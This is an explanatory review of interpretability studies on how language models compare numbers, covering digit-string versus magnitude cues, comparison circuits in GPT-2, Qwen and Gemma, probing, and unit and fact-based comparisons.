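Both kinds of representation seem to influence how models judge similarity. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral 8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

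The researchers compared the ratings with two measures. Edit distance is the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. The second measure is based on log distance and works out as almost exactly one minus the smaller number divided by the larger. The two can disagree sharply:

| Pair | Edit distance | Log-based distance |
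|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 199 and 200 | 3 | 0.005 |

Together, the two measures explained an average of 72.6% of the variation in the ratings (R² = 0.726). Marjieh and colleagues also marked the numbers as integers, as in int(100), or as strings, as in str(100).

| How the prompt presents the numbers | R², log distance only | R², edit distance only | R², both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marking | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
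| Marked as integers | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Marked as strings | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

Labeling the numbers as strings in the prompt increased the importance of edit distance, and labeling them as integers reduced it. Log distance was the better predictor in every case, but edit distance still improved the fit with the integer label.

The question "How similar are the two numbers?" doesn't specify a kind of similarity, and 100 does look more like 200 than 199 does, so these ratings aren't errors. The results also provide little evidence about digit count, because most pairs in this range have equal digit counts and edit distance therefore mostly reflects which digits they share.

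The researchers also tested three of the models in other bases. In Llama 3.1 70B, the R² for edit distance alone rose from 0.11 in base 10 to 0.37 in base 4, while the R² for log distance fell from 0.78 to 0.34. The model may have relied more on the digit strings because it was less able to work out the values of unfamiliar numerals. But the two numbers differ in digit count in about 41% of pairs in base 4, compared with 18% in base 10, so differences in length could explain some of the rise.

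Linear probes could recover both numerical and string similarity from inside Llama 3.1 8B. The predictions of a probe trained on log distance had a correlation of 0.92 with log distance. The predictions of a probe trained on edit distance had a correlation of 0.65 with edit distance, but also 0.53 with log distance, so that probe didn't separate the two cleanly.

### The test-tube task

Marjieh and colleagues then tested whether similar digits could lead a model to a wrong decision. In one example, they told each model that it needed a compound at 331 parts per million and had to choose between test tubes at 231 and 357. The right choice is 357, which is 26 away, whereas 231 is 100 away. But 231 looks more like 331 because only one digit differs.

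They built thousands of such triplets with three-digit and five-digit numbers and showed the two options in both orders. The table gives error rates for the two Llama models, which made the most errors, and for GPT-4o, which made the fewest.

| Model | Three digits | Five digits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.86% | 47.03% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.38% | 19.04% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

All three numbers in a triplet have the same digit count, so the longer-is-larger rule can't explain these errors, but the shared digits might. In Llama 3.1, 331, 231 and 357 are three unrelated tokens, so shared digits can influence the comparison only if the model has learned which digits each token contains. Levy and Geva's probes suggest that the closely related Llama 3 has learned this.

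However, the wrong option was always the one that looked more similar, so any error counts as string bias. A model that guessed would be wrong 50% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B came close to that with five-digit numbers, so it might have been unable to do the task. Replacing 231 with 242 would help test this, because 242 is still much further from 331 than 357 is but shares no digit with 331 in the same place. If the model made far fewer errors with 242, shared digits would be a likely cause.

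A low error rate doesn't prove that a model compared values, because a model could get every triplet right just by matching first digits. In each triplet, only the right option starts with the same digit as the target, as 357 and 331 do.

GPT-4o's results also show that similarity ratings predict decisions poorly. Edit distance alone explained about 36% of the variation in its ratings, compared with 11% for Llama 3.1 70B. Yet GPT-4o made almost no errors in the test-tube task, while Llama 3.1 70B chose the wrong tube in more than 10% of the three-digit cases.

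## How models compute a comparison and turn it into an answer

A model's hidden states contain information about a number's digits and its approximate magnitude. To answer which of two numbers is larger, the model has to combine information about both numbers, compare them, and turn the result into a word or a number. Digit count could influence any of these steps, for example through neurons that respond to a number's length regardless of its digits.

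Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) together do most of this computation. Each layer has one MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token's vector separately. An MLP can compare two numbers only after attention heads have brought information about both to the same token.

Researchers have traced these steps in small or old models, which make errors that frontier models now almost never make on plain comparisons.

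### Years in GPT-2

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit ending above 32 is valid here. On average, the model gave valid endings 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers fed a version of the sentence whose start year ended in 01 to one component at a time. If that component mattered, the model should start to accept years that were too early. They found that attention heads in layers 5 to 9 carry the start year to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 raise the scores of later years. No single neuron made the comparison, but the summed contributions of ten neurons from one MLP roughly did.

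This circuit could do most of the task alone. When every other part of the model received the 01 version, the gap between valid and invalid endings was still 72.7 points. But the circuit also operated when the correct answer was an earlier year. If a sentence gave the year an event ended and had to be completed with the year it started, GPT-2 still predicted later years.

Every start year and every possible ending had two digits, so the experiment couldn't reveal a separate path for length. But in GPT-2's embeddings, the endings 02 to 09 formed a cluster apart from the rest, even though they also have two digits. A break at 10 can therefore arise without a change in digit count, which adds to the doubt about what caused the jump Cacioli found there.

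*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a later analysis by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, broke GPT-2's MLPs down into simpler features. One of the most influential features mainly promoted endings above 60, almost regardless of the start year, so it could promote the invalid ending 62 when the start year was 1790. A general preference for large numbers would often give a valid ending without any comparison. However, Goodfire chose the features using a single sentence with the start year 1711, for which almost every large ending is valid.

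### A comparison traced step by step in Qwen

The most detailed account of a comparison comes from Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to complete sentences such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The model was right on all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. They describe the following steps:

1. By layer 13, the hidden state at each number's last digit represents its magnitude along a single direction, on a roughly logarithmic scale.
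2. In layer 14, one attention head copies the first number's magnitude to the last digit of the second number.
3. Six neurons in the layer 14 MLP compare the two numbers or identify their size, each within a limited range of values.
4. Six neurons in the layer 15 MLP combine these results into a signal for which position holds the larger number.
5. Later layers use that position to write out the number.

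After the second step, one hidden state contains both magnitudes as a sum:

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, f₁ and f₂ convert them to positions on their scales, and v₁ and v₂ are the directions of those scales. The directions are almost perpendicular, so the model can change one magnitude with little effect on the other.

Activation patching supports this account. The researchers copied the magnitude of 99 from a prompt about 99 and 61 into a prompt about 12 and 61, and the model then answered 12. It treated the first number as the larger but took the digits of its answer from the second prompt. Copying the first number's magnitude had the predicted effect in 94% of 400 test cases.

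Copying the whole hidden state at a number's last digit into another prompt sometimes produced an answer that mixed digits from two numbers. In one case, copying the state from the 70 in a prompt about 55 and 70 into a prompt about 55 and 33 made the model answer 30, which has the first digit of 33 and the last digit of 70. A model can therefore write the wrong number even when it picks the right position.

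All the patched pairs had different tens digits. A path that carried only the tens digit would have given the same results, so patching doesn't show that the model compares complete values here. The model must use the units digit somewhere, because it also got pairs such as 61 and 68 right. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have other ways of reaching the same answer.

The two numbers in each test question also always had the same number of digits. The only pair of different lengths was 12 and 4, in the worked example at the start of each prompt. If the magnitude scale continues across lengths, the model may not need a separate step for length, because longer whole numbers are already further along the scale. One way to test this is to switch off the head that copies magnitude and compare the model's answers on 995 and 1000 with its answers on 990 and 995, since both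 pairs are about the same distance apart on a logarithmic scale. If the model still got the first pair right but not the second, it would probably have a separate path for length or leading digits.

Models can also compare values when a question contains no numerals, so they can't rely on digit count. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) asked models such questions, for example whether one footballer was born before another. It found directions in the hidden states that predicted properties such as birth year. Shifting the hidden states along these directions affected the models' answers more than random changes did, although the advantage was small for latitude.

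### Circuits for two, four and eight digits

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) looked for comparison circuits in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" correctly 98.1% to 99.8% of the time. Comparing only the first digits would give the right answer for about 94% of random four-digit pairs, so the models used more than the first digit.

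The researchers swapped the two numbers in each question, which reverses the answer, and copied internal values from one version to the other. They tested Qwen2.5-3B on numbers with two, four and eight digits, and the same two attention heads in layer 24 had the largest effect at each length. The table shows how much of the difference between the two versions' answer scores each head restored.

| Digits in each number | Head 5 | Head 7 | Next most important head |
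|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 14% | 5% |
| 4 | 37% | 20% | 7% |
| 8 | 47% | 29% | 9% |

The model therefore seems to use the same heads for short and long numbers. But both numbers in a pair always had the same length, so this doesn't show how the model compares numbers of different lengths.

Bhardia and colleagues argue that these heads create the greater-than signal. When they plotted the last token's hidden states in two dimensions, questions whose answer was "yes" were mixed with the others before layer 24 and separate after it. But the heads could also be copying the result of a comparison made earlier at another token. That would fit the account of Qwen2.5-7B above, where the comparison is complete by layer 15 at the second number. The most important head that Bhardia and colleagues found in that model is in layer 18, late enough to pass the result on. If the heads are copying, a path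 for length is more likely to lie in earlier layers, at the tokens of the numbers.

All four Qwen models relied on one or a few prominent heads. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the two kinds of question separated before the layer with the most important head, and Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread over many heads. Gemma's results support this, since its top three heads each restored only 7% to 8% of the difference. The evidence for Llama is weaker because its top head restored 23% and its second 9%, a larger gap than in Qwen2.5-7B (22% and 13%).

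The same experiment could include numbers of unequal length. Swapping the numbers in "Is 1203 > 987?" doesn't change the number of tokens in Qwen, so the last token stays in the same place. Researchers could compare each head's effect on equal-length and unequal-length pairs with the same log ratio. If different heads mattered for the unequal-length pairs, that would be evidence of a separate path for length.

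### A claimed length heuristic in Gemma

Singhvi (2025) makes the most direct claim that a model has such a path. The study tested Gemma-2-2B-IT on six sets of 500 questions, each asking whether one item was greater than another. The items were whole numbers, decimals or strings of text, with equal or different lengths. The decimals in each pair had the same whole-number part. The research took about 15 hours and appeared on a personal website, so its findings are best treated as preliminary.

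The table shows how often the model answered "yes". The accuracy figures combine the two kinds of question in each set.

| Set | "Yes" when correct | "Yes" when wrong | Accuracy | Length rule would score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, different length | 99% | 29% | 85% | 100% |
| Whole numbers, equal length | 99% | 26% | 86% | 50% |
| Decimals, different length | 100% | 85% | 58% | Depends on the pairs |
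| Decimals, equal length | 100% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Strings, different length | 13% | 15% | 46% | Depends on the pairs |
| Strings, equal length | 27% | 24% | 51% | 50% |

A model that relied only on length would do far better on whole numbers of different lengths than on those of equal length. Gemma did about equally well on both, and most of its errors came from its bias toward answering "yes".

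The results for decimals don't fit a length rule either. Gemma correctly answered "yes" to all 254 questions where the first decimal was larger and the lengths differed. Unless the sampling was very unusual, the first decimal was shorter in many of these questions, and a length rule would have produced "no" for those.

Singhvi's case for a length heuristic rests instead on the model's hidden states. For each set of questions and each layer, the yes-minus-no direction is the difference between two averages:

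Δ = (average hidden state when "yes" is correct) − (average hidden state when "no" is correct)

The alignment between the directions for two sets, A and B, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(A, B) = (Δ_A · Δ_B) / (‖Δ_A‖ ‖Δ_B‖)

An alignment of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Most of the numeric sets had alignments above 0.85 with one another, but whole numbers of different length aligned with the others at only about 0.6. Singhvi takes this as a sign that the model compares these numbers in a separate way, based on length.

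Two directions with an alignment of 0.6 still have a lot in common, since random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have an alignment near 0. The lower figure could also come from how the questions were built. When the whole numbers differ in length, the first number is longer if the correct answer is "yes" and shorter if it is "no". The difference between the averages therefore includes any information about which number was longer, even if the model doesn't use it to answer.

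Length would mostly cancel out in the decimal set, because the longer decimal is sometimes the larger and sometimes the smaller. That could explain why decimals of different length didn't have an unusual direction.

Distance in value is another possible cause, because whole numbers of different lengths are usually further apart. In Qwen, the neurons that Hindupur and colleagues found in layer 14 each respond to a limited range of values. If Gemma has similar neurons, pairs whose numbers are far apart could activate different neurons and so produce a different direction. A larger distance might also explain why, according to Singhvi, the model formed a correct internal representation soonest for pairs of different lengths.

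Even if Gemma does use length here, that would be a shortcut only if it did the same with decimals.

For each numeric set, Singhvi lists the 30 neurons in the last layer that push the model hardest towards wrong answers. The lists for equal-length whole numbers and equal-length decimals share 26 neurons. The list for different-length whole numbers shares only 14 with the list for equal-length whole numbers and 13 with the list for different-length decimals. Unequal length therefore seems to change which neurons matter, but there is no sign of a single group of length neurons used for both whole numbers and decimals.

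Four controls would help decide what the unusual direction means:

- **Reverse half of the questions.** Asking "Is 995 < 1000?" as well as "Is 995 > 1000?" would mean that "yes" no longer goes with a longer first number. If the alignment then rose above 0.85, the low figure probably came from the original link between length and answer.
- **Match the log ratios.** The pairs (98, 103) and (93, 98) are about equally far apart, but only the first differs in length. If matching removed the unusual direction, distance would be the likely cause.
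- **Add leading zeros.** Writing 995 as 0995 makes it as long as 1000 without changing its value. If this raised the alignment, digit count would be a likely cause, although leading zeros are unusual enough to have effects of their own.
- **Remove the unusual part of the direction.** If the model then failed on 995 and 1000 but not on 995 and 959, it would be using that part to compare numbers of different length.

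Only the last of these would show that the information affects the model's answers.

### How the last layers turn a comparison into "yes"

Singhvi also looked at how the answer develops from layer to layer. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its final hidden state with a vector for that token. Subtracting the vector for "No" from the one for "Yes" gives a direction along which the model's preference can be read at any layer:

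r = (W_yes − W_no) / ‖W_yes − W_no‖

A hidden state favours "yes" if its value along r is positive and "no" if it is negative. The model's accuracy measured this way was close to chance in most layers, peaked at layer 23, and fell by layer 25, the last layer, where it was near chance for decimals. Singhvi puts the accuracy just before the last layer at 80% to 90% and concludes that the model has the right answer internally but the last layer corrupts it.

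The last layer may only shift the model towards "yes". Suppose that questions whose correct answer is "yes" have values between 5 and 7 along r, and the others have values between 1 and 3. The two groups don't overlap, but every value is positive, so the model always answers "yes". Singhvi's plots of the last layer are consistent with this, since they still show a clear separation between the two kinds of numeric question.

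Singhvi looked for the cause of the errors by copying values from layer 24 into layer 25 within the same run. Replacing the last MLP's values, or the whole final hidden state, raised accuracy. Replacing other parts made little difference or lowered accuracy. This is reasonable evidence that the last MLP contributes to the errors.

Singhvi then ranked the 9,216 neurons in that MLP by how strongly they pushed towards the wrong answer, and switched off the worst 50. Accuracy rose, most for whole numbers of equal length and decimals of different length. Switching off only about ten neurons also helped. The results were similar when Singhvi chose the neurons on one set of questions and tested the model on another, so the gain did not come merely from fitting particular questions.

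However, almost all of the model's errors on numbers were "yes" answers, so the ranking would mainly pick out neurons that favour "yes". Switching them off could raise accuracy without improving the comparison. A simple check would be to subtract a constant from the score for "yes" while leaving the neurons on. If accuracy rose as much as it did with the neurons off, the neurons might have nothing to do with numbers.

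In their last layers, other models also develop preferences that have little to do with the question. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found that models favour small digits when they write numbers, and that this bias arises mainly in the final layers. The digit 1 had little advantage in the middle layers but a strong one in the final ones.

With the 50 neurons turned off, the remaining errors on decimals still depended on length when the correct answer was "no". Singhvi suggests that a length heuristic remains. Reading the digits after the decimal point as a whole number could produce the same pattern, and pairs such as 9.8 and 9.07 would help distinguish the two explanations.

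### Numbers in different notations

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* measured the gap between probes and answers in seven open models, using pairs such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The researchers trained a linear probe for each model on 8,000 pairs, then tested both the probe and the model on 1,600 others. They also fine-tuned the models (trained them further on the task). The table shows the percentage of correct results.

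| Model | Model's answers | Probe | Answers after fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning with probe term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
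| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 57.3 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

Part of the gap arises because Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B tend to name the second number. When the two numbers in the worked example at the start of the prompt were swapped, Llama-2 switched to always naming the first, and Mistral showed a weaker tendency in the same direction. The models were imitating the example, so their wrong answers are weak evidence of how they compare numbers. With up to five examples, in which the correct answer alternated between first and second place, this bias disappeared in both models and accuracy rose.

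The comparison between probes and answers is also uneven, because each probe learned from 8,000 labelled pairs while the models were given only one example. After training on the same 8,000 pairs, the models reached an average accuracy of 91.6%, which closed most of the gap.

High probe accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the hidden states contain an exact comparison of values. Both numbers in a pair had the same digit count before the researchers converted one to scientific notation. A rule that compared only the first digits (5 and 5 for 5.7 × 10² and 580) would therefore score about 94% if the numbers were drawn uniformly. Most of the probes did only slightly better.

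This design also leaves out the step that depends on length. To compare 5.7 × 10³ with 580, a model has to compare the exponent of one number with the digit count of the other. In the test pairs, both numbers always had the same order of magnitude, so a model or probe could ignore the exponent and the digit count. Pairs with different orders of magnitude would show whether the models can do this step.

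The researchers also asked whether the hidden states contain the result of a comparison or just two separate magnitudes. They used probes to estimate each number's magnitude, then compared the estimates. The accuracy of this method fell to chance when the numbers differed by less than about 15%. A probe trained to pick the larger number directly, from the hidden state at the end of the question, did better on close pairs, and much better in four of the seven models. Those four had probably made some comparison by the end of the question, even when they then gave the wrong answer.

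However, a single scale of magnitude may not cover both decimals and scientific notation. A probe of Mistral-7B trained on both notations was very accurate on both. But a probe trained only on decimals explained just 56% of the variation for numbers in scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34% for decimals.

Fine-tuning tested whether better internal information leads to better answers. In one version, the researchers trained the model and a probe together by minimising

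L = L_LM + 0.02 × L_probe

where L_LM measures the error in the model's written answers and L_probe measures the error of a probe that reads which number is larger from a late layer. Adding the second term raised average accuracy by a further 3.2 percentage points, from 91.6% to 94.8%. The gain was largest in the DeepSeek model based on Qwen, at 11 points. Llama 3.1 got slightly worse, by about ten of the 1,600 questions. The researchers chose the learning rate and the weight of the probe term together, so ordinary fine-tuning may not have had the learning rate that suited it best.

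The researchers caution that "Probing reveals representation, not usage." The extra training changed the hidden states and the answers at the same time, so it doesn't show that the answers depend on the information the probe reads. Copying only that information from one run to another, as Hindupur and colleagues did in Qwen, would test this directly. If the model's answer stayed the same, the probe would have found a comparison that the model doesn't use.

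## Testing which cues explain a model's choices

The unusual direction in Gemma and the probes for numbers in different notations both reveal information in a model's hidden states, but the model may not use that information to answer. Another approach is to list the cues a model might use, check how well each one predicts its choices, and then change the most promising ones inside the model.

A cue can predict a model's choices even if the model never uses it. Suppose a model always picks the larger of two positive whole numbers. When the numbers differ in length, the larger one is also the longer one, so digit count predicts all of these choices. Researchers therefore test whether a cue improves a prediction that already includes the true difference between the numbers, and by how much. Digit count would not improve the prediction for this model.

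### Comparing quantities with units

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They asked the models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" Units make it easy to create a conflict between two cues. In this example, the larger number, 110, is paired with the smaller unit.

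The correct answer depends on the margin between the two quantities, which is their log ratio with a sign:

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the numbers, and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units, in metres for lengths. A positive margin means the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, in base 10:

- **Number difference:** log 110 − log 1.2 ≈ 2.04 − 0.08 = 1.96
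- **Unit difference:** log 0.01 − log 1 = −2
- **Margin:** 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

The margin is negative, so 1.2 m is larger, but only by about 9%.

Qwen3-4B-Base scored 100% when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other (a margin between 1 and 2 in either direction). It scored between 75% and 79% when the quantities differed by a factor of less than 1.6 (a margin within 0.2 of zero). A model that compared values imprecisely would also do worse on close quantities, so this drop doesn't show which cues the model used.

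### Surrogate models and partial R²

To find the cues, Sasaki and colleagues built surrogate models, simple regressions that predict a language model's preference from a chosen set of cues. They measured preference as the average log-probability per token of the first quantity as the answer, minus the same average for the second. They trained each surrogate on 20,000 pairs and tested it on 5,000 others.

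The table shows how much of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences each surrogate explained (its R²) for metric lengths. Boundary pairs are those with a margin within 0.2 of zero. A negative R² means the surrogate did worse than predicting the average preference every time.

| Cues in the surrogate | All pairs | Boundary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True margin | 69% | 2% |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 69% | 4% |
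| Exact number and unit differences | 71% | 6% |
| Thresholded number and unit differences | 84% | 75% |
| Signs of the number and unit differences | 82% | 76% |
| Digit count and thresholded unit difference | 67% | −11% |
| First digit and thresholded unit difference | 63% | 19% |
| Digit count, first digit and thresholded unit difference | 72% | 16% |

The thresholded cues are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the first number is more than ten times the second. The signs record only which number is larger and which unit is larger.

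Partial R² measures what a set of cues adds to the true margin, as a share of what the margin left unexplained:

partial R² = (R² with margin and cues − R² with margin alone) / (1 − R² with margin alone)

Across all pairs, the margin alone explained 69.0% of the variation, and adding the thresholded differences raised this to 83.6%. The thresholded differences therefore explained 14.6 of the remaining 31.0 percentage points, a partial R² of 47%. For boundary pairs, the partial R² was 74%.

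The thresholded differences alone explained 83.6%, so adding the margin made no noticeable difference.

The exact differences did much worse than the thresholded ones, although they contain more information. A linear surrogate must give every tenfold increase in the number difference the same weight. With thresholds, the step from "smaller" to "larger" can count for more than later steps, and the model's preferences seem to follow that pattern.

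This also means that the 2% figure understates the role of the true margin. A straight line fitted to all pairs changes little between −0.2 and 0.2, so it would miss a preference that rises steeply there. When the researchers replaced the linear surrogates with small neural networks, the margin explained 36% of the variation in boundary pairs, while the number and unit differences explained 74%. Two quantities on a common scale also explained 36%. Both pairs of inputs determine the margin, so the number and unit differences must explain more because of how they divide up the information.

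The two signs always conflict on boundary pairs with different units. Metric units of length differ by a factor of at least ten, so when two quantities are nearly equal, the larger number must belong to the smaller unit, as with 110 cm and 1.2 m. A solver that used only the two signs would have to guess on these pairs, but it would get every pair with matching units right. If the researchers drew the units and the logarithms of the numbers uniformly, about 39% of boundary pairs would have matching units, and this solver would score about 69%. Qwen scored 75% to 79%, which suggests that it also used some finer information about size.

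The pattern was weaker when a question could mix metric and imperial lengths. For boundary pairs in that setting, the signs alone did worse than predicting the average, and the thresholded differences explained only 30% of the variation, compared with 59% to 75% in the other unit systems.

### Digit count as a rival cue

These results are the clearest evidence against digit count as the main cue in this task. Over all pairs, the thresholded unit difference alone explained 38% of the variation. Adding digit count raised this to 67%, while adding the thresholded number difference instead raised it to 84%. On boundary pairs, where the cues are easiest to tell apart, digit count did not help. The best surrogate with digit-based cues reached 19% there, using the first digit rather than the digit count.

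However, the number format limits what the test can show. Every number had exactly three decimal places, so 110 cm appeared as 110.000 cm and 1.2 m as 1.200 m. The number with more digits was therefore always the larger number, and digit count was only a coarse measure of magnitude. The paper illustrates the digit cue with 12.300 and 9.5, which differ by three digits, but in this format 9.5 would be 9.500 and the difference would be one digit.

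Digit count was coarsest for small numbers. Written to three decimal places, every number from 0.001 to 9.999 has four digits if the leading zero counts, though the largest is almost 10,000 times the smallest. If the researchers drew the logarithms of the numbers uniformly, 57% of the numbers fell in that range. Unlike the number difference, digit count could not distinguish between these values, so it would have predicted the model's preferences less well even if the model gave some weight to length.

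The test also contained no pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, where the smaller number has more digits, so it can't show what a model does when length and magnitude conflict. A fairer version would vary the number of decimal places, for example by pairing 1.2 m with 115.34 cm in one question and with 115 cm in another.

Removing trailing zeros was the only change that altered digit count without altering value. It changed the choice in about 14 of the 840 affected pairs (1.7%). But most of the 840 were probably far from the boundary, where a small effect of length would rarely reverse a choice. If the pairs were spread evenly over the researchers' 18 bands of margin, about 93 were boundary pairs. If all 14 changes were in boundary pairs, 15% of those choices changed, so length could still matter somewhat when the quantities are close.

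### Changing the cues inside the model

A surrogate can fit a model's preferences well without matching what happens inside the model. Sasaki and colleagues therefore used distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching. It learns a rotation of the hidden state that puts the information about each chosen variable into its own set of dimensions. The experimenter can then replace one set with its values from another question and leave the rest unchanged.

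For example, the experiment might start with 110 cm and 1.2 m, where the correct answer is the second quantity:

1. Take the number difference from a question about 5 m and 2 km: log 5 − log 2 ≈ 0.40.
2. Take the unit difference from a question about 7 m and 40 cm: log 1 − log 0.01 = 2.
3. Add them: 0.40 + 2 = 2.40. The sum is positive, so the model should now pick the first quantity, 110 cm.

The researchers repeated this with other ways of dividing up the same information. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B-Base gave the predicted answer, averaged over three layers. These results come from a version of the test that used the same starting questions and target answers throughout. Guessing would score about 50%.

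| Variables replaced | Predicted answer given |
|---|---|
| Number difference and unit difference | 89.1% |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 80.8% |
| Number difference and each unit separately | 80.5% |
| Each number and each unit separately | 77.7% |

The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit, where the model has just finished reading both quantities. Results fell near 50% with untrained rotations, and also when each source's values were put into the wrong set of dimensions, so the effect depended on the learned dimensions and wasn't a side effect of disturbing the hidden state. The number and unit differences also outperformed the alternatives in the other models tested.

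This is good evidence that the two differences affect the model's answers. It is weaker evidence that the model uses heuristics, because the predicted answers came from adding the two differences exactly. A model that computed the true margin by comparing the numbers, comparing the units and adding the results would pass this test perfectly. The main evidence for heuristics comes from the surrogates, which show that the model's preferences follow coarse versions of the differences.

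The researchers did not try to change digit count in this way. In their data, digit count rises with the number difference, so the dimensions that carry the number difference might also carry information about length.

### Facts, fame and order of mention

Models can also compare quantities that the question doesn't state. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as which of two rivers is longer. The questions covered ten attributes, including building height, city population and the heat of chilli peppers. There are no digits to count, but as with written numbers, a model can answer from what it knows about the values or from a cue that often goes with them.

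The researchers also asked each model for the values themselves. A model that gives 1,200 km for one river and 900 km for another should pick the first as the longer, but the models often didn't. Comparing a model's own numbers gave the right answer substantially more often than asking it to choose, and the smallest models' choices were barely better than chance.

The measure of what the models knew is somewhat lenient because, when a reply contained several numbers, the researchers kept the one closest to the true value. They did this to avoid picking up dates and figures in other units, but it could also count a confused reply as correct. That may explain part of the gap between the models' numbers and their choices.

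Lehmann and colleagues tested three cues:

- **Popularity:** how often people view pages about each item, since famous rivers tend to be long.
- **Order of mention:** which item comes first in the question.
- **Co-occurrence:** how closely an item's name is associated with words such as "longest" rather than "shortest", according to a set of word embeddings.

Popularity and co-occurrence often match the right answer. The more popular river was the longer one in 61% of pairs, so a model that knew the lengths would often appear to choose by popularity. But among chemical elements, the more popular one had the higher atomic number in only 24% of pairs, because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are better known.

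To separate the cues from the truth, the researchers recorded whether each of the three cues favoured the right answer, and whether the model's own numbers did. They then drew the same number of questions for each of the 16 combinations of these four yes-or-no properties. In the resulting subset, popularity favours the right answer half the time, whether or not the model's own numbers do.

Balancing discards most of the data. For Qwen3-32B, it left 3,872 of 18,322 questions about rivers and 78 of 864 about peppers. The balance for peppers was not exact because 78 questions cannot be divided evenly among 16 combinations.

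The researchers measured each cue's effect with a risk ratio, which is the model's accuracy when the cue favours the right answer divided by its accuracy when the cue favours the wrong one. A ratio of 1 means the cue has no effect. For order of mention, they divided the accuracy for the model's preferred position by the accuracy for the other position.

| Cue | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order of mention | Almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B |
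| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Co-occurrence | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| Model's own numbers | About 1.5 in the largest models |

A ratio of 2 would mean, for example, 70% accuracy when the right answer was in the preferred position and 35% when it was in the other. Order had the largest effect of the three surface cues in every model. In most of the small and medium-sized models, order also had a larger effect than the model's own numbers.

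### Why larger models chose better

A simple regression that used only the three surface cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own numbers did. But it was right only 59% of the time for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 50% for random guessing. Many of that model's choices followed neither the cues nor its numbers.

Larger models chose more accurately, but not always because they had better knowledge. Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but chose less accurately. To see why, Lehmann and colleagues compared questions where the model's choice matched only its own numbers with questions where its choice matched only the surface cues. In the 1-billion-parameter models, the gap between the two numbers was about the same in both groups of questions. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the gap was 0.79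 standard deviations larger where the choice matched the model's numbers.

The researchers conclude that larger models switch between two strategies, relying on their numbers when those are reliable and on surface cues when they aren't. More simply, a model might always add up all the cues, including the difference between its numbers. A large difference would outweigh fame and order but a small one would not, so the model would appear to switch strategies even though it used the same one throughout. The researchers looked only at outputs, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

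### Step-by-step reasoning

Letting a model write out its reasoning reduced the influence of surface cues. In three Qwen 3 models, it raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points and increased agreement between the models' choices and their own numbers by nearly as much. The effects of popularity, order and co-occurrence became negligible in the two larger models, but order still had a large effect in Qwen3-1.7B.

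The agreement was still far from complete. In many of the replies that Lehmann and colleagues read, the model seemed to choose an answer before recalling any numbers and then gave numbers that supported it. A written comparison of two values is therefore weak evidence that the comparison produced the answer.

Some apparent inconsistencies arose because the test compared the model's choices with numbers it gave when asked directly, which could differ from the numbers in its reasoning. When asked directly, Qwen3-8B put the Dragon's Breath pepper at 1 million on the Scoville scale of heat and the Trinidad Scorpion Butch T at 1.4 million. While reasoning about which was milder, it put Dragon's Breath at about 2.5 million, close to the true figure, and correctly chose the Trinidad Scorpion, which its direct answers had rated as the hotter of the two.

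Questions that contain the numbers avoid this problem, because the model doesn't have to recall them. In an example from Sasaki and colleagues, a Qwen 3 model trained to reason converted 4.597 cm to 45.97 mm and then correctly judged 46.431 mm to be larger. Its reasoning could be looser when the quantities were far apart. It called 0.047 mm a tiny fraction of a millimetre and 53.358 cm "way larger", which was sound reasoning for that pair.

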